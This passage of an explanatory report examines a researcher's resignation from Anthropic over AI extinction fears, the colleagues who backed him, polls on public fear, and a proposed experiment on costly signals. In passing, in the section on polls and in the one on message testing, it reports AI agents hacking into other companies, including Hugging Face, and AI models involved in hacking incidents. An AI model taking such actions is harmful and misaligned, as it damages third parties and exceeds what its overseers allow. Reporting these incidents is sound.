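Two senior researchers still at Anthropic replied to the thread within a day. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, not the company, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

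Their replies back some of his claims much more firmly than others.

| Coxon's claim | What Hubinger or Marks wrote |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Both agreed |
| Senior people are afraid | Marks said concern rises with seniority |
| Companies continue because they distrust their rivals | Marks agreed, and added commercial pressure |
| It could happen by the end of the decade | Hubinger gave a risk above 10 percent within ten years |
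| Anthropic is not acting responsibly | Hubinger said it was "trying its best" but had no plan to align superintelligence |

Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, but Coxon's deadline is 2030. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think nearly all the danger lies after Coxon's date. Financial Express (2026) also quotes Hubinger's view that Anthropic is neither ready to align a superintelligent system nor on track to be. That is a serious admission from the person who leads the work, but it is not a claim that the company behaves irresponsibly.

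Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, but this is harder to confirm. At least one of the company's most senior researchers had clearly thought about the stakes. Days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His post also supports Coxon's broader warning, independently of the resignation.

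Dario Amodei's agreement was less direct. The weekend after the thread, he published an essay calling for a collective slowdown in developing the most powerful models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. But Amodei did not accept that his own company should slow down alone, and Coxon's later complaint about lip service shows that Coxon was not satisfied.

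### Whether the colleagues mattered more than the shares

Coxon's lost shares mainly help a listener judge whether he is telling the truth about other people's fears. Two of those people, Hubinger and Marks, have replied themselves, and their replies don't depend on Coxon's motives. Hubinger can hardly be mistaken about his own belief. Even if Coxon had lied about his equity, the public would still have good evidence that senior researchers at Anthropic fear extinction.

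In the earlier invented example, a listener starts at 10 percent and one insider reports that colleagues privately fear extinction. The example can be extended to several insiders.

| What the listener hears | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One report without a sacrifice | 24% |
| Three independent reports without a sacrifice | 72% |
| One report with a sacrifice | 82% |
| One report with a sacrifice and two without | 97% |

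On these figures, one costly report is slightly stronger evidence than three free ones. The comparison overstates the strength of Coxon's report, because it assumes that losing his shares left him with nothing to gain, when he could still have gained attention. It also overstates the combined strength of his colleagues' reports, because it treats them as independent. Hubinger and Marks work for the same company, and if a wish to make its technology sound powerful influenced one of them, it could have influenced both.

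Anyone who suspects that the warnings are marketing therefore has some reason to care that Coxon no longer had a stake in Anthropic, since Marks and Hubinger worked for the company when it was about to sell stock. Their knowledge makes it more likely that the warnings are informed, while his lack of equity reduces the suspicion of marketing, so the two together are more convincing than either would be alone.

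Coxon may also deserve some credit for the replies, since Hubinger and Marks were answering his thread and might not have spoken so bluntly that week without it. His resignation may have helped the public most by getting better-placed people to talk. Hubinger and Marks gave up no shares by replying, although criticising an employer in public has other risks.

In *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, the trade publication ContentGrip judged that the colleagues' agreement was more damaging to Anthropic than the departure. That is an opinion about the company's public image, not a measurement of what people believed. Nolan also saw the endorsements as the difference between this resignation and earlier ones. Bilal Chughtai's departure from Google DeepMind later that month got less attention, but he was repeating a warning that was already famous.

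None of this makes extinction by 2030 much more likely, since all three men could share the same mistake.

### The accusations against him

Critics began investigating Coxon within hours. Some of their charges are about his honesty, while others are about his judgement or only about why so many people saw his post.

| Accusation | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| He worked at Anthropic for less than two months | Honesty, and how much he saw of the company |
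| He took a scholarship from a funder of AI safety work | How he came to hold his views |
| Campaigners shared his thread within minutes | How the thread spread |
| A communications firm helped him after he denied any outside help | Honesty, and what he expected to gain |
| A pretraining researcher is no expert on extinction | Accuracy |
| A slowdown is the wrong response | Policy |

Townhall reports that in 2022 Coxon received $20,000 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI safety. The sum is trivial compared with a researcher's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic, and is unlikely to have bought his loyalty four years later. But it may suggest that he was interested in long-term risks before he had any inside knowledge. If so, a listener should assume that his general fear of AI partly predates his work in the industry,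 and give more weight to what he learned there. This history also makes it less likely that he invented his fears for publicity in 2026.

Moskovitz is also an investor in Anthropic, as Townhall points out. If he had secretly organised the resignation, he would have been attacking his own investment shortly before its stock-market debut.

Three well-known campaigners, including Kokotajlo, shared the thread within 15 minutes. An official at another of Moskovitz's organisations was the fourteenth person to share it. Critics took this as a sign of coordination, and there was some, as Coxon says he asked about ten people to share the post. According to Kleine Zeitung, he told CNN that he wrote it in advance, revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". He had also given the Wall Street Journal an interview. People who believe something terrible is coming have good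 reason to plan how to tell others, so planning is weak evidence of insincerity.

His denial of outside help is more troubling. On 9 September the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." The technology publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day of his denial. Asianet Newsable's summary of the investigation notes that the firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

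Coxon may have thought Baier was asking who was behind his decision to speak, and so not considered help with bookings relevant. He is not publicly listed as a client, and the email alone does not prove that he had hired the firm or knew of every approach it made. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions. If the report is right and he knew about the firm's work, "Not at all" was misleading at best.

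That would give listeners reason to be slower to accept claims that rest on Coxon's word alone, such as his account of what Anthropic intends to do in 2027. His claim about colleagues' fears would still be credible, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it. The firm's involvement could also change what his sacrifice shows. If he had professional help lined up before he resigned, he may have expected much more attention than a researcher posting alone would get, and someone who badly wanted attention might have given up unvested shares for it. Pirate Wires did not dispute his claims about AI risk.

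Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, attacked Coxon's expertise instead. He compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is fair in one respect, because pretraining research teaches a person how models acquire their abilities but much less about whether a future system would turn against people. According to Free Press Journal, Coxon also co-wrote OpenAI research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but he had spent only a week in his safety role when he resigned.

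Delangue's objection does not weaken the claims about what researchers privately believe, since a technician can accurately report what other technicians say. It also does not apply to Hubinger, who specialises in alignment and shares much of Coxon's fear, so a critic who rejects the forecast still has to answer Hubinger's reasons for it.

Other opponents argue about what to do. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta oppose a broad slowdown and prefer safeguards that let development continue, according to Asianet Newsable. Both run companies that profit from fast AI development, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully, as with Coxon's, but not to dismiss them.

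### What the polls measured

Polls published after the thread found widespread fear of AI, but they differ too much to show that Coxon contributed to it.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, published by 2 October 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Almost three in four |
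| YouGov, 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online, five to seven days after Coxon's thread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. Someone who chose "moderate" might have meant a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, so many of these 63 percent may be far less worried than Coxon.

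In the same poll, 48 percent of respondents wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by how people voted in 2024. Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters were equally likely to think destruction almost certain, at 17 percent each, but 58 percent of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters.

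Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn of human extinction truly believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. These leaders had not resigned or given up their shares, so many people seem willing to accept that a warning is sincere without any sacrifice. A costly resignation could do the most to persuade the quarter who suspect marketing, but Public First did not ask about people who had resigned.

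People can distrust an AI executive and still believe him when he says that his own product is dangerous, much as they would believe a car dealer who warned them about his own cars. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Quinnipiac also found that 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, but that Americans worried much more about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans, which was Coxon's central fear.

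### Why Coxon cannot take the credit

The difference of about ten points between the first two polls, taken two weeks apart, doesn't show that fear rose. Public First asked people to rate a risk, while Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned, and people can answer differently worded questions differently without having changed their minds.

The gap between two of the polls suggests how much wording might matter. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In YouGov's, 44 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. Someone can rate a danger as moderate without thinking of themselves as concerned. Trump voters and conservatives overlap heavily, though not completely, and the 16-point difference is far larger than any plausible effect of one resignation.

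YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison because it tracks the same concern over time. Since 2023, the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 percent. But most or all of the liberal increase over those three years could have come before Coxon posted his thread. If the thread frightened Americans in general, it is also odd that conservatives are no more concerned than they were in 2023, although an earlier fall in their concern could have hidden a recent rise.

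To detect an effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before 8 September and again just after. Even then, the two polls could easily miss a small change. Each poll the size of Politico's has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about 3.1. Suppose a fifth of American adults saw the thread and it moved one in ten of them from seeing little risk to seeing at least a moderate one. The national figure would rise by only 2 points, which is within that margin.

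A larger rise would still have several possible causes besides the resignation. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident involving its own models in the week of the resignation. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, and its president announced the start of "the AGI era". Pachocki's warning came out around the same time.

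The effect of Amodei's essay is the hardest to separate from that of Coxon's thread. The essay appeared on the weekend that Public First began its fieldwork, so respondents could have heard from both men. The Blaze writes that warnings by former and current Anthropic employees prompted the essay. If so, Coxon was indirectly responsible for part of its influence on the public. But Amodei had already signed the July statement asking for ways to slow automated AI research, and might have written the essay anyway. A poll that found a sudden rise in fear on 13 September could not show whether people were reacting to Coxon, who had given up his shares, or to Amodei, who still had his.

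## Testing whether former insiders persuade better than other messengers

The polls that followed Coxon's thread could not separate his effect on the public from Amodei's. An experiment could, by randomly assigning people to see the same warning from different speakers. No published experiment appears to have done this with a former AI employee, or to have varied whether people learn what the speaker gave up. Researchers testing other messages about AI have mostly compared topics, news items or events.

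### Tests of messages about AI

In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents hacking into Hugging Face, and participants stopped dismissing the danger as fearmongering.

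Engagious removed the speakers, added the incident and rewrote other parts of the script at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. If the incident made the difference, a departing researcher might win over more conservatives by describing it than by describing their own career. Engagious's report also omits the dial scores, the number of participants and the sponsor.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared message topics in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four of 18 messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. According to the abstract, existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six themes among people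 aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, conclude that campaigners should avoid talking about extinction. Their method can't show that such messages fail, because some theme must rank last even if every theme would make people act. They also collected responses in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a concrete example.

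The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, came closer to measuring belief. In April 2023 it gave seven groups of 50 Americans an article or video about AI, and asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Average estimates rose in every group, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Two articles tied for the smallest rise, one by Barten and Yampolskiy in *Time* and one from Fox News about Geoffrey Hinton, who had not yet left Google.

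The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in *Time*, CNN, CNBC or *The Economist*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did, and the two *Time* articles had very different effects. The speaker, outlet and text all varied together, so the study can't show whether Hinton was a less persuasive messenger than Yudkowsky or the article about him was just less alarming.

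Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source of a message separately from its content, with funding from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. They gave 2,142 Americans one of four short texts, or none. The texts claimed either that AI could cut energy use in buildings or that it could consume as much electricity as a whole country, and credited the claim to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating, compared with people who read nothing.

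| Claim | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the claim moved opinions by about 50 points, while changing the source moved them by at most 2. The source made a reliable difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With that many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

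This is some evidence that people care more about what a message claims than about who delivers it. But neither source had anything obvious to gain or lose, so participants had little reason to suspect either, and a sacrifice should matter most when people are suspicious. Brodeur and colleagues also designed their experiment to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment of that size would miss a real difference of 0.1 about 70% of the time.

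### Whom people say they trust

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys of a national panel of American adults. Waves in 2023 and early 2024 each had more than 1,500 respondents, according to the center's *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists' Credibility Slips*. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that people rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at an average of 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and a score almost as high for scientists in general. It also reports that political ideology explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists, against 31 percent for climate scientists.

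People rated AI scientists poorly mainly because they thought the work was causing unintended consequences. A departing AI researcher belongs to this distrusted group but shares the public's concern, and is warning of a very large unintended consequence. Low trust in AI scientists may therefore do little to reduce trust in someone who criticises the field, though the surveys did not ask about people who had left it.

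The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked American adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. The sources people trusted included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. Coxon plans to work for a non-profit, so the public's response to him might depend on whether a journalist calls him a non-profit researcher or a former Anthropic employee.

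### Why these answers do not measure belief

People can trust a speaker without accepting the message. In the climate studies, a researcher's lifestyle affected his credibility much more than it affected support for the policies he advocated.

Dial scores have a different weakness. They measure approval of the words as listeners hear them, so a warning can score highly without changing anyone's mind. Someone who already fears AI, for example, may turn the dial up throughout and finish as frightened as before.

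Asking people whether a message changed their minds is no better. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. To answer accurately, they had to remember how concerned they had been three minutes earlier and compare. Some may only have meant that they agreed with the material.

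Researchers can avoid this by asking for the same estimate before and after, but they also need a comparison group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4.

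The audience had chosen to hear a talk about extinction and knew which answer the speaker hoped for. They might also have raised their estimates after an hour's discussion of the subject with anyone. Having someone else give the same talk to a second audience would have shown how much Soares himself contributed. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which exaggerates the change. Participants chose from broad ranges, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people moved up one range, and 61 percent did not move at all.

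Support for regulation doesn't measure belief in catastrophe. In the first round of dial tests, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment could test the effect of financial sacrifice by describing a fictional researcher who resigns from an AI company after three years. Half the participants would read that she left two months before $1 million of her shares vested and lost them, while the other half would read that she left two months after and kept them. Her job, her reasons for leaving and her warning would be the same in both versions.

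Leaving the shares out of the second version would be simpler, but readers might guess that she had lost something, just as many viewers of Mark Lynas's plain clip guessed that he had changed his mind. An extra group whose version doesn't mention shares would still help show whether people find her more believable for losing the money or less believable for keeping it.

The researchers would split each half again, giving some people a strong argument and the rest a weak one. The strong version might describe the Hugging Face attack and explain why a more capable system would be harder to contain. The weak version might cite the many films in which machines turn on their makers. The researchers should first test on other people whether the strong version is more convincing, as Petty and colleagues did. A control group would read about something unrelated, to measure what people believe without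 any warning.

Participants would answer questions like these, in this order.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050? |
| Policy support | Should the government be able to halt the training of more capable AI? |
| Sincerity | Does she believe what she says? |
| Expertise | How much does she know about whether AI could escape human control? |
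| Zealotry | Would she change her mind if the evidence changed? |

The question about belief would come first because someone who has just called the speaker honest and expert may feel obliged to agree with her. The last question would ask what happened to her shares, since a sacrifice that readers did not notice cannot have influenced them. Brodeur and colleagues similarly checked whether people remembered the source.

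About three weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions without showing the statement again. They could begin by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, an open question that Existential Risk Observatory has used since 2022. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that about a quarter of the 300 people in one survey named AI. The question doesn't mention AI, so participants can't easily tell which answer the researchers want. It would be useless straight after the statement, when everyone would have AI in mind.

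Comparing messengers would require additional groups to read the same argument from a current employee, a university researcher, an executive, an official or a member of the public. The argument would have to use only public information, because most of these people could not describe a company from the inside. This would make the comparison fair but remove the former employee's main advantage. If the former employee was no more persuasive than the university researcher, it would show that people do not find someone more believable just for having worked at an AI company, though they might still value what a former employee had seen there.

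### How many people it would take

Suppose losing the shares raises belief in the risk by 0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's estimates is 30 percentage points, that is a rise of 3 points, slightly less than the sacrifice added for the 10 percent listener in the earlier invented example. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

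The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. A simple comparison of two groups therefore takes about 3,140 people.

Testing whether the sacrifice helps a strong argument more than a weak one requires far more participants. The researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error, which doubles the number needed per group to about 3,140. With four groups, the total is about 12,560.

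Some participants will not return for the second round. In an experiment on election misinformation, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,432 American voters and then 4,385 in a second wave, or 81 percent as many. At that rate, the experiment would need about 15,600 people at the start to finish with 12,560. Brodeur and colleagues offered $0.75 per survey. Paying that much for each round would cost about $21,000, before the survey company's fees and any extra groups.

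The researchers could recruit fewer people if they also asked everyone for an estimate a week before showing them the statement. If those earlier estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them would remove about half of the random variation, and only about 6,400 people would need to finish the study. Asking immediately beforehand would be riskier, because participants might stick to the number they had just given.

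The researchers could also check whether the sacrifice matters most to people who suspect the speaker's motives. They could ask participants in advance whether AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it. If a quarter thought the warnings were marketing, roughly as in Politico's September poll, the full experiment would include about 3,140 such people, just enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations among them.

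### What each result would mean

The next table gives invented average estimates of the risk, in percent, for readers of the strong and weak arguments.

| What the sacrifice does | Shares kept: strong / weak | Shares lost: strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| Makes any argument more believable | 30 / 24 | 33 / 27 |
| Makes people check the argument less | 30 / 24 | 31 / 28 |
| Makes people check the argument more | 30 / 24 | 32 / 23 |
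| Looks like zealotry | 30 / 24 | 27 / 21 |
| Makes no difference | 30 / 24 | 30 / 24 |

The first pattern would support the theory that people treat a sacrifice as evidence of sincerity, if sincerity ratings also rose. The theory would gain more support if belief rose most among people who had suspected that the warnings were marketing.

If losing the shares narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments, that would suggest people trusted the speaker instead of examining her reasons. If it widened the gap, the sacrifice would seem to have surprised them into looking more closely. In the table, each pattern changes the gap by 3 points, the smallest change that an experiment with 12,560 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

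A fall in belief would support the zealotry theory only if people also thought the researcher was less open to evidence. They might instead think that anyone who gives up $1 million by quitting two months early has poor judgement in general.

If belief did not change, the speaker ratings would help explain why. People might already have thought her sincere when she kept her shares, or they might have found her more sincere when she gave them up but doubted that she knew enough. Either result, together with a clear advantage for the strong argument, would support Lyons and colleagues' conclusion from the Lynas study that arguments matter more than costly signals.

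If the effect disappeared after three weeks, that would mean learning about the lost shares can sway people on the day they read about a resignation, but probably not by the time they vote or answer a poll.

### Where such a test could go wrong

With five measures, two rounds and several groups, researchers could easily find one striking difference by chance and present it as the main finding. They should announce the main comparison before collecting data, as Brodeur and colleagues did with their main predictions. They should also report the range of effects consistent with the result, so that readers don't mistake a small experiment's failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none.

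The people running the test may want a particular result. The Observatory, the Future of Life Institute, Soares and Wilson all hope to make the public take AI risk more seriously, and Engagious tested its pro-safety script against an optimistic one that it describes as full of weak arguments. To guard against bias, a sceptic of extinction warnings and a supporter could write the statements together and agree in advance which results would count against each of their views.

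Participants' politics could also hide an effect. If the sacrifice impressed one party's supporters and annoyed the other's, the average might not change, so the researchers should record how participants vote. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

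Coxon's post spread so widely that many Americans would have seen a similar warning before the experiment began, which makes it harder to test whether people believe someone like him. Some would assume the fictional researcher was based on him and judge her by what they thought of his OpenAI shares. Researchers could ask at the end who had heard of him and analyse those people separately, or run the experiment in a country where few people had. People there might also know less about how AI companies pay their staff, in which case the statement would have to explain what it means for shares to vest.
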